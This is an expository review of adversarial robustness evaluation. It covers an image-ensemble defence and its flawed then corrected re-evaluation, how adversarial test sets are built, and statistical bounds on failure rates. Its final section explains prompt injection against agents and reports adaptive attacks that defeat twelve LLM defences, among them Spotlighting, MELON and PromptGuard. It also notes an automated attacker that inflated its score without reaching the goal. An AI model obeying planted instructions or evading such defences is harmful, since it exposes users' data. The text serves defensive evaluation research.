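In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined several views of the image with predictions from several layers of one network. They presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's system takes a CIFAR image of 32 by 32 pixels and makes versions at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise to each version, enlarges it to full size and adds noise again. It also shifts each version by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network receives all four versions together. The idea came from human vision, in which the eye constantly makes small movements and resolution is lower away from the centre of the view.

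They then trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer. When they attacked the final prediction to change it from "dog" to "car", for example, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still predicted "dog". Attacks on early layers had little effect on late ones, and attacks on middle layers mostly affected middle layers. They took this to mean that a combination of layers would be hard to fool. But each attack targeted only one layer. The three detectors had also seemed quite independent when He and colleagues attacked them one at a time, but an attack on all three together defeated them.

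Fort and Lakshminarayanan combine the layers with a rule they call CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one very confident layer. For example, if an attack on a picture of a dog fools the last of three layers, CrossMax limits that layer's effect on the combined result, even if that layer is very confident.

| Layer | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 5 | 1 | 2 |
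| Late | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 3.7 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

Averaging gives "car" because of a single large score. CrossMax first subtracts the highest score in each row, so that each layer's highest-scoring class gets 0. The rows become (0, −3, −2), (0, −4, −3) and (−10, 0, −12). It then subtracts the highest score in each column, which is 0 for dog, 0 for car and −2 for ship.

| Layer | Dog | Car | Ship |
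|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Late | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Median | 0 | −3 | −1 |

Finally, it takes the median of each column, and "dog" wins. When there are many layers of unequal quality, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use a high-ranking score, such as the third highest, instead of the median. They compare the rule to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

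The same table shows how CrossMax can mislead a gradient attack. The final score for "dog" stays at 0 as long as "dog" is the top-scoring class in the early and middle layers, so its gradient is zero. For small changes, the final score for "car" depends only on the early layer. The gradient of an average would include information about how every layer responds, but most of that information is missing from CrossMax's gradient.

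A combination of three such networks, without adversarial training, scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The best models on RobustBench at the time scored 73.71% and 42.67%. A little adversarial training raised the combination's scores to 78.13% and 51.28%. However, its CIFAR-10 scores came from only 128 images, so their standard error of about four points is too large to rank these models against the leader.

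Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave two reasons to think that gradient masking had not inflated the scores. First, attacks on their network produced changes that people could recognise, such as a pear turning into two apples, which suggested that the gradients carried real information. Second, replacing the last step of CrossMax with an ordinary average reduced accuracy under attack from 57.81% to 39.06%, a smaller drop than they had expected if CrossMax were masking gradients.

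Neither reason is conclusive. The recognisable pictures were made with changes of up to 128/255, 16 times the limit in the robustness test, and a search that works at that size may still fail at 8/255. The network in the second test had also received some adversarial training, which could account for the accuracy that remained. Both versions still had random inputs that could mask gradients. A more direct check would be to make attack images using the average and try them on the full defence.

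### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) made that check in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the defence with its released code and got AutoAttack scores similar to those published with the code.

Before designing an attack, they used two tests for gradient masking. They plotted the network's loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, where a gradient search could easily get stuck. The surface became much smoother when they held the random choices fixed.

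The other was a unit test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which runs an attack on a problem with a known answer. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image has a fooling image nearby. A sound attack should then find one every time. The attack from the original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time, so its failure against the real defence was poor evidence of robustness.

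Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages, with L∞ changes of up to 8/255 on 100 test images from each dataset.

| Stage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack images made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
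| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of two attacks for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The first improvement, using PGD instead of AutoAttack, needed no knowledge of the defence. Zhang and colleagues think PGD did better because its many steps helped it cope with the noise. Next, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the full defence. On CIFAR-10, this step alone lowered accuracy by more than 21 points. Images made without CrossMax fooled the full defence much more often than images made with it, as one would expect if CrossMax had only been making such images harder to find. They should have fooled it less often if CrossMax had been a real obstacle.

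Averaging over the randomness lowered accuracy by a further 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100, and the last refinements lowered it by another 16 and 6 points, respectively. On a sample of 32 images, using more than 100 random draws per step gave no consistent improvement.

The second attack in the last row came from an independent evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. It used the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, with the same replacement for CrossMax and the same averaging as the first attack. Its changes could be up to three times the 8/255 limit early in the search but had to be within the limit by the end. On its own, it reached 13.8% and 15.9%, so two attacks with different search procedures gave similar results.

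Zhang and colleagues report that AutoAttack had a success rate of 52% on CIFAR-100, while their own adaptive attack had one of over 85%. Those rates count as successes the images that the network already got wrong before any attack. Among the 64.1% of images that it got right, AutoAttack succeeded on about 25% and the adaptive attack on about 79%, so the gap is even larger.

Results varied by a few points between runs because of the defence's randomness, and the sample was small enough that a different set of 100 images could shift them by a few more. These variations are far too small to explain a drop of 51 points on CIFAR-10 or 34 on CIFAR-100.

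### The error in the first attack

These are corrected figures. In November 2024, four of the team published an earlier version, in which they claimed to bring the defence's accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce that attack, got inconsistent results and found a mistake in the code, which he describes in Fort (2025), *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

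The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round limited the change to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's image rather than the original, so the changes added up. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255, or 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. No classifier can withstand changes that large, so near-zero accuracy under them doesn't measure robustness at 8/255.

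Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The corrected report puts the excess at ten times the limit, while Fort puts it at up to 20 times, the maximum over all 20 rounds. One image that Fort shows had a change of 83/255, about ten times the limit.

For the new version, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images to disk and wrote a separate program to test them against the defence and the original data. Attacks need this kind of check as much as defences do.

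Fort also argued that the properly limited defence keeps "non-trivial" robustness. In his tests, a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls the figure preliminary and doesn't give the number of images or the attack settings. He describes the version that Zhang and colleagues attacked as a quick demonstration, but they call it the official code and say the larger models behind the best published scores were never released.

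The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different models. Fort's note responds to the first version of the attack, so the 54-layer model has not been tested against the corrected version, which cut the released model's accuracy to about 14%. Even if the 20% figure is correct, it is less than half of the 48% originally claimed and well below the 42.67% of the best adversarially trained model at the time. No independent team appears to have tested the 54-layer model since. Hugging Face's *self ensembling resnet152*, a third-party reproduction of the defence, includes training settings but no results under attack.

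### Can a change of 8/255 alter the right answer?

Fort also argues that an attack succeeds only if the right answer stays the same, as it is supposed to throughout the perturbation set. If an attack makes a picture of a house look like a road to people too, a network that answers "road" hasn't made a mistake.

As evidence, Fort showed two attacked images to a lecture audience in November 2024 and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most of them mistook the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the network had.

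The demonstration shows that this can happen, but not how often. Fort chose the two images, and the short list may have steered people towards the network's answer. He doesn't report how the audience labelled the unaltered images, and a picture of 32 by 32 pixels can be hard to identify even without an attack. A proper test would mix attacked and unaltered images without telling raters which were which, and let them choose from every class.

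Some other evidence supports his view. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images no longer clearly showed the labelled object after attacks within 8/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan cite work by Elsayed and colleagues in which attacks on networks also partly misled people, though only when they saw the images very briefly. Zhang and colleagues found that some but not all of their successful changes had a recognisable form, such as one that turned a cat into a dog. However, they displayed the changes separately and magnified them, so a person might recognise a dog in the change and still see a cat in the altered picture.

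The original scores are too high even if the attack changed the true labels of some images. If 7% of the CIFAR-10 images were invalid for this reason and an evaluator left them out, accuracy would rise only from 10.9% to about 11.7%. The 7% figure comes from attacks on another network, and the share could be higher here because this defence's gradients tend to produce recognisable shapes. But the evaluator would have to discard about 82 of every 100 test images to raise accuracy to the original 61.8%. The attack turned only about 78 of every 100 from right to wrong, so discarding all of those would still leave accuracy below the original score.

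## How adversarial test sets are built and what a score on them shows

The attacks that broke the image ensembles searched for changes that would fool one particular network. An adversarial test set is instead a fixed list of hard inputs, which its makers found once with the models they had at the time. Everyone afterwards tests on the same list, so the test takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but a score depends partly on how the makers chose the inputs.

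### Photographs that a reference model gets wrong

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding those that are easy to confuse, such as two similar breeds of terrier. They then followed four steps.

1. They downloaded photographs of these classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, relying on users' labels and tags.
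2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if a network got any crop right or gave the right class more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of each kind of mistake, such as confusing a Persian cat with a lynx.
4. They went through the remaining photographs by hand and picked clear ones that showed only one of the classes.

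For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. They kept the 8,925 that the networks misclassified, reduced those to 1,452 by limiting repeats of the same mistake, and then picked 80. The full test set has 7,500 photographs.

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs from these classes right. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% and the larger ResNet-152 6.1%. A vision transformer, a different kind of network invented after work on the dataset began, scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% right.

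### People writing against a live model

In natural language inference, a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to write statements that would fool a model. A writer saw a passage and a target answer, wrote a statement to fit that answer, and immediately saw the model's probabilities. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third decided when they disagreed.

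One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That is definitely correct, but the model answered "neither".

In round 1, the writers tried to fool BERT-Large, a language model trained on two earlier inference datasets. In rounds 2 and 3, they tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models, which are stronger than BERT and had also been trained on the items from earlier rounds. Nie and colleagues picked one of these models at random for each turn so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The share of statements that caused verified errors was 18.3% in round 1, 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3, which used more varied passages. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

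The test set has 3,200 items, all verified model errors, so the round 1 model scores 0% on the round 1 test. Guessing would score 33%. After training on all three rounds and the earlier datasets, a RoBERTa model scored 73.8% on round 1, 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. It scored 92.6% on SNLI, one of the earlier datasets.

### Automatic edits of existing items

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a test set called AdvGLUE by applying 14 attack methods to items that already had right answers. The items came from five tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Some methods swap words for synonyms or add typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Others rephrase the sentence or insert a random web link. AdvGLUE also includes items that people wrote, some of them from Adversarial NLI.

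The test set's builders made most of the automatic edits by attacking BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models, and kept an edit only if it also fooled the other two. They dropped edits that replaced more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining item, and it stayed in if at least four agreed on the original label. The test set has 4,978 items.

Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the automatic attacks' output either changed the meaning or misled people too, but their breakdown suggests a lower figure. They first filtered out 60–80% of the edits because these didn't fool all the reference models or changed too many words. Of the edits that reached the human checkers, roughly 50–70% failed because the checkers disagreed or the right answer had changed. Even this lower figure means that an automatic text attack's raw success rate can be badly inflated.

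BERT-Large scored 33.7% on AdvGLUE, compared with 85.8% on the ordinary tasks. The best model in the original evaluation, DeBERTa-Large, scored 60.9%, compared with 92.7%.

### Generated images that fool models

An image generator can produce combinations that are hard to find in photographs. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "a backpack in the wheat field" or "a backpack made of leather". They combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, then kept images that fooled four reference models: a ResNet-50 and three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Paid workers checked that the object was still recognisable, or at least that it could serve the same purpose. This left 4,835 images.

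The larger of CLIP's standard versions got about 94% of the unfiltered generated images right. It scores 0% on the finished set because it was also one of the reference models, and the filter kept only images it got wrong.

Two vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, did much better than the classifiers. MiniGPT-4 scored about 72%, but it only had to choose between the right answer and one wrong answer, so guessing would have scored 50%. The CLIP versions not used as reference models scored about 22% on a different test, in which they chose from the whole list of classes.

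The table compares early scores on the four sets with scores on ordinary data. It includes only models that the makers had not used to select the test examples.

| Test set | Reference models | Model tested | Score | Score on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Two ResNet-50s | ResNet-152 | 6.1% | usually 90% or more |
| Adversarial NLI | BERT, then RoBERTa | XLNet, trained on all rounds | 55.1% | 91.8% |
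| AdvGLUE | BERT and RoBERTa | DeBERTa-Large | 60.9% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet-D | Three CLIPs and a ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | 12.6% | 67.7% |

These are historical figures for models that are now years old. They show how hard the sets were when they came out.

### What selecting against a model does to the scores

Suppose models A and B each get 10% of a pool of 10,000 items wrong, and a test-maker keeps only the 1,000 items that A gets wrong. A now scores 0%. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, B still scores about 90%. If B makes the same mistakes as A, it also scores 0%. The two models are equally accurate on the full pool, but B's score on the test depends only on how many of A's mistakes it shares.

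This is also why such a set becomes less informative as models change. A new model can score higher because it makes fewer mistakes or because it makes different ones. In the example, replacing A with B raises the score from 0% to 90%, even though the error rate on the original pool does not fall. Measuring progress would require collecting B's mistakes too.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect with 18 language models and four datasets. It used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy items. AFLite takes a reference model's internal representation of each item, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the items that most of them get right, and repeats the process on the rest. Phang and colleagues used each model in turn as the reference model and tested all 18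 on the remaining items.

Filtering with stronger reference models left items that were harder for nearly every model. But the ranking of the models changed with the reference model. When a model was tested on items filtered with the same pretrained model, it usually fell several places and never rose. The only models that didn't fall several places were the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

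Some of the change in model rankings after filtering is probably noise. On MNLI, a set of inference problems, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest reference model, they all scored between about 35% and 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. When scores are this close together, a few items can change the ranking.

Test sets that people write against a live model show signs of the same bias. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large, the opponent in rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, scored well below chance on those rounds. Most other models scored around chance, and the largest DeBERTa models did better. Phang and colleagues caution that only two of the models they tested had served as opponents in such datasets, too few for a firm conclusion.

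Selection can't explain all the results, though. On AdvGLUE, ELECTRA-Large scored 41.7%, lower than RoBERTa-Large at 50.2%, even though RoBERTa was a reference model and ELECTRA wasn't. On ImageNet-D, the CLIP versions not used as reference models scored higher than ResNet-101, even though three of the four reference models were CLIPs. The items evidently expose some weaknesses that many models share. Filtering with several models helps to find these. On ImageNet-D, each additional reference model made the set harder for models not used in the filtering, though difficulty increased less after the fourth.

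### Why ambiguous items pile up

Filtering a dataset for items that a reference model gets wrong also collects items with wrong labels. Suppose 200 of 10,000 items are mislabelled, and the model's answers never match a wrong label. If the model gets 5% of the other 9,800 items wrong, the filter keeps 490 real mistakes and 200 mislabelled items, so 29% of the new set is mislabelled. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, the filter keeps 98 real mistakes and the same 200 mislabelled items, so 67% is mislabelled.

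Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Five people had labelled each item in two of their datasets, and the stronger the reference model, the less those people agreed about the items that survived the filter. Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because an item can be difficult or have more than one defensible answer. But scoring only the majority answer as correct penalizes a model for giving a reasonable minority answer.

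Human checks remove many such items, as they did during the making of AdvGLUE, but not all of them. On most AdvGLUE tasks, a randomly chosen annotator still matched the majority answer only 85–92% of the time. If two models both score above 90% on such a set, the difference between their scores may come mainly from items on which annotators disagree.

### Hard photographs and small changes

A network could classify all 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A correctly and still fail on a slightly altered copy of each, so a high score would not show that the network withstands small changes to an image. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has this combination of high accuracy on unaltered images and no robustness to small changes.

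Robustness to small changes doesn't guarantee a good ImageNet-A score. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, slightly below an ordinary one's 2.17%. Training on repainted images, which had helped networks cope with many distortions, added 0.13 points. Pretraining on roughly ten times as many photographs raised the score to 11.4%, and changes to the network's design helped more.

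The ImageNet-A photographs are hard partly because of unusual poses and backgrounds, and they differ from ordinary photographs by far more than the attack used in adversarial training can alter an image. A designer who expects both unusual photographs and attacks has to measure robustness to each.

### Training on adversarial data

Developers also train models on adversarial items, hoping to prevent the mistakes that earlier models made. In Adversarial NLI, models generally scored higher after training on more rounds of data. But the training and test items came from the same procedure, so part of the gain could come from learning how people write when they are trying to fool a model.

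Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, used a randomised experiment to separate these explanations. They asked 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, and randomly assigned each writer to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA or write questions without a model. All the writers worked from the same pool of passages and got the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

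They then trained models on about 11,300 questions of each kind, keeping the number of questions per passage the same. The table shows how often a RoBERTa model gave exactly the right answer.

| Training questions | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 48.0% | 72.5% |
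| Written without a model | 42.9% | 74.4% |

Training on questions that fooled BERT raised the score on similar questions by 6.3 points and lowered it on ordinary questions by 6.5. Most of the gain came from the way people write when they want to fool a model, as the middle row shows. Restricting the training set to successful attempts accounted for only 1.2 points of the gain but 4.6 points of the loss.

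Models trained on adversarial questions also usually did better than models trained on ordinary questions on three older adversarial test sets, but they typically did worse on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources. Kaushik and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added the new questions to existing training data. Robustness to one kind of hard question evidently doesn't extend to unfamiliar questions in general.

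People write adversarial questions slowly, so Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, used a language model to write them. They trained it partly on questions that people had written to fool earlier models. Their system picks a passage, finds phrases that could be answers and writes a question for each. It then uses the agreement between several question-answering models to discard doubtful question-answer pairs or replace their answers.

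People who tried to fool a model trained with the synthetic questions succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without them. This is better evidence than a score on an old test set because people wrote new questions against each model. The synthetic questions also improved results on nine of the 12 datasets on which Kaushik and colleagues had usually seen losses.

The two studies compare different things, so both results can be right. Kaushik and colleagues replaced ordinary questions with the same number of adversarial ones, or added modest numbers of each. Bartolo and colleagues added a large synthetic set to training data that already contained both ordinary and adversarial questions, and some of the benefit may have come from having more data. A model trained only on the synthetic questions did much worse on adversarial tests than one trained on human-written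 questions. Phang and colleagues cite work by Wallace and colleagues in which many successive rounds of human writing produced better models.

Training a model on part of an adversarial test set of photographs may not help it at all on the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%.

### What a clean test run says about an attacker

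With a success rate of 8.8% per question, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 60% chance (1 − 0.912¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Even a much lower success rate can be too high when an attacker has many tries.

Suppose a spam filter catches all of 3,000 altered spam messages, drawn independently from some source. If its true failure rate on messages from that source is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

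p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

A filter with a failure rate above 0.1% would therefore have less than about a 5% chance of passing every test, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. If a filter passes n tests without a failure and n is large, the bound is about 3/n.

The true rate might still be 0.05%, since a filter that bad passes all 3,000 tests about 22% of the time. An attacker who sends 10,000 independent messages from the same source then gets at least one through with probability

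1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10000 ≈ 99.3%.

To keep this probability below 1%, the failure rate would have to be about one in a million. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about three million tests with no failures.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but test sets often contain several edits of the same original. Suppose the 3,000 messages are 30 edits of each of 100 originals, and all the edits of one original succeed or fail together. The tester then has only 100 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 3%. Dependence can also hurt the attacker. For example, sending the same message 10,000 times to a filter without random components is no better than sending it once.

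Attackers who learn from each try can do much better than those who try independently. For example, the toy filter marks its seven-point message as spam as long as the score stays above 3, and an attacker may add any two of 1,000 other words. "Minutes" and "attached" each lower the score by 2, and no other word lowers it by more than 1. Of the 499,500 pairs, only "minutes" and "attached" get the message through, because any other pair leaves a score of at least 4. A tester who tries 3,000 random pairs has a 99.4% chance of finding no failure.

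An attacker who can see the filter's score tries each word in a separate message, notes which two lower the score most, and adds both. This takes at most 1,001 messages and always works. A white-box attacker reads the two weights and needs only one message. The failure rate of 0.0002% is correct for random pairs, but it doesn't apply to either attacker, because neither picks pairs at random.

Even a perfect score on an adversarial test set, like one on random edits, bounds a mail filter's failure rate only for items made and selected in the same way. The bound doesn't apply to ordinary mail, because the test's makers looked for unusual messages. It also doesn't apply to attacks by someone who searches for that filter's own mistakes.

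### What fixed sets do well

Fixed test sets are good for exposing shortcuts. While sorting photographs for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. These associations help on ordinary photographs but fail when the object or its usual background appears without the other. A developer who knows about a shortcut can collect training images in which the association doesn't hold.

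Detailed labels make a test set more useful for finding where a model fails. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, hand-labelled the Adversarial NLI development items by the type of inference they require. AdvGLUE reports a separate score for each kind of attack. DeBERTa-Large got 75% of the items with typos right but only 23% of those from Adversarial NLI.

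A fixed test set is also a sensitive way to compare two versions of a model, since both face the same items. Suppose an update lowers a model's score on 1,000 items from 80% to 77%. If each version had been tested on its own random sample, the drop would be only about 1.6 standard errors and might be chance. But if both were tested on the same items, and the updated version newly gets 60 wrong and 30 right, the drop is about 3.2 standard errors. The developer can also look through the 60 regressions to see what broke, which would be possible even if equal gains had kept the score at 80%.

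Comparing two versions of a model on an adversarial test set is fair only if neither version had a special role in choosing the items. An updated model will almost always beat its predecessor on a set built from the predecessor's mistakes. Developers who use the set to choose between many versions also start to fit their models to it, even if they train no version on its items. AdvGLUE makes this harder by keeping its test items hidden and requiring developers to submit their models for scoring.

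### Covering combinations of changes

A list of hard inputs may miss whole ranges of conditions that a system will encounter. A lane-detection network might work in fog or with motion blur but fail when both occur, and testing each separately would miss that failure. Software testers have a systematic method for such cases, and *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) extends it to neural networks.

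Suppose a tester can change an image's scale, contrast and blur, each at six levels from 0 (no change) to 5. There are 6³ = 216 combinations. A covering array is a smaller set of tests that includes every pair of levels for any two of these changes. Here, 36 tests are enough. The tester runs every combination of scale level a and contrast level b, and sets the blur level to the remainder when a + b is divided by 6. Any two of the three levels then determine the third, so every pair appears exactly once.

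Those 36 tests find any failure that depends on one or two of the changes. If a failure needs a particular level of each of the three changes, the array has only a one-in-six chance of including that combination. Covering arrays therefore work best when most failures involve few changes. That is often a reasonable assumption about accidental faults, but an attacker has no reason to stick to combinations of two.

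TestifAI estimates the results for combinations it doesn't run. In this example, it runs the 91 tests with at most two changes and predicts the other 125. If the changes act independently and the model correctly classifies 90%, 80% and 70% of images under each one alone, it should correctly classify 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. Changes often interact, so TestifAI trains a random forest, a large group of decision trees, on the results for one and two changes. Arif and colleagues tested it on four image tasks and one language task, with combinations of three and four changes. Its estimates of average accuracy were off by less than 7%, and it needed 60–80% fewer runs of the model under test.

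Predicting how a system will handle combined changes from its results on one or two changes saves a lot of testing for someone who wants to know how it will do in bad weather or poor light. But the prediction is least reliable for the failures an attacker would look for first, because results for one and two changes may not reveal a failure that appears only when three combine.

Even running all 216 tests would not measure robust accuracy. Each test applies one combination to every image and reports the share the network still gets right. Suppose 100 of the combinations each fool the network on a different 1% of the images, and the other 116 fool it on none. The network then scores at least 99% on every test, but an attacker who can choose the combination for each image can fool it on every image.

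## Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks compared on the same defences

A fixed test set can't show what an attacker would find by studying one defence and searching for its mistakes. Researchers measure the difference by running fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defence. Most of the recent comparisons test language models, where the attacker writes text instead of altering pixels.

### What makes an evaluation adaptive

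An adaptive attacker needs to know the defence and use a search objective suited to it, as in the joint attack on a classifier and three detectors described earlier.

A failed attack is evidence that a defence is robust only if the attacker had a large enough computing budget. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. Cryptography also relies on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking a good cipher would take far more than current technology can supply.

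Evaluators also have to check that each successful attack obeys the rules and reaches the attacker's real goal. The faulty attack on the image ensemble exceeded the size limit. One of the automated attackers used by Nasr and colleagues raised its score without reaching the real goal, by exploiting a language model's tendency to repeat text, so the higher score revealed little about the defence. They checked all their attacks by hand for this kind of error.

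Knowing the defence doesn't help an attacker much without a good search for attacks that work. *RATION* (2026), which introduces a defence for AI agents, includes an attack written by hand with that defence in mind and never revised. This attack succeeded less often than the benchmark's ordinary fixed attack.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting attacked images and bypassed all ten. An altered image counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, showing that each performed much worse under attack than its designers had reported, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The three ensembles described earlier were among the thirteen.

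*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analyses have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against altered images to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so papers on attacks tend to break many at once. These counts don't give a failure rate for all defences, because researchers chose which ones to attack and had little reason to publish failed attacks.

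### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a language model do something its developers forbid, such as give dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. Prompt injection is especially serious for agents, which are language models that can use tools, because the planted text might make them send private data to a stranger.

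All the attackers repeatedly proposed inputs, scored them and used the most promising ones to make new proposals. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose the wording. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train a second language model to write better attacks. Evolutionary search keeps a varied pool of past attempts and uses a language model to improve on them. The fourth group was more than 500 people who entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

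For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table gives the highest success rate of any automated attack against each defence. The rates are for Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro where they tested that model, and otherwise for the model they used for that defence. The figure for MELON comes from Llama-3.3 70B.

| How the defence works | Attack success rate |
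|---|---|
| Changes the model's prompt | Spotlighting 99%, RPO 98%, prompt sandwiching 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel has no comparable percentage because it was tested on whether an attacker could make the model do a different task. The attacker succeeded, and the model did that task about as accurately as it would have without the defence.

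Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. They also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. Such defences work only for a limited set of tasks, but the twelve failures are not evidence against them.

How well Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching work depends a lot on the base model. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks on these defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their adaptive attack, an evolutionary search, succeeded more than 95% of the time. For each model, the next table gives the success rate of fixed attacks, then of adaptive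 attacks.

| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist injections. The fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model without Spotlighting, so Spotlighting lowered the success rate by at most four points. On Gemini, the fixed attack often got past both defences.

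On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, so it couldn't show whether either defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which suggests Spotlighting helped there. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would also give a high success rate against this model, but they didn't test this, and their search results varied a lot from run to run.

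Attacks on the MELON defence give a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request, which the attacker isn't supposed to know, and raises an alarm if the agent still uses the same tools. The search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% with full information.

The human attackers beat all 40 challenges in the competition. On the 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. But the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. An automated search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a skilled person would also fail.

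### Checking the comparisons made in 2026

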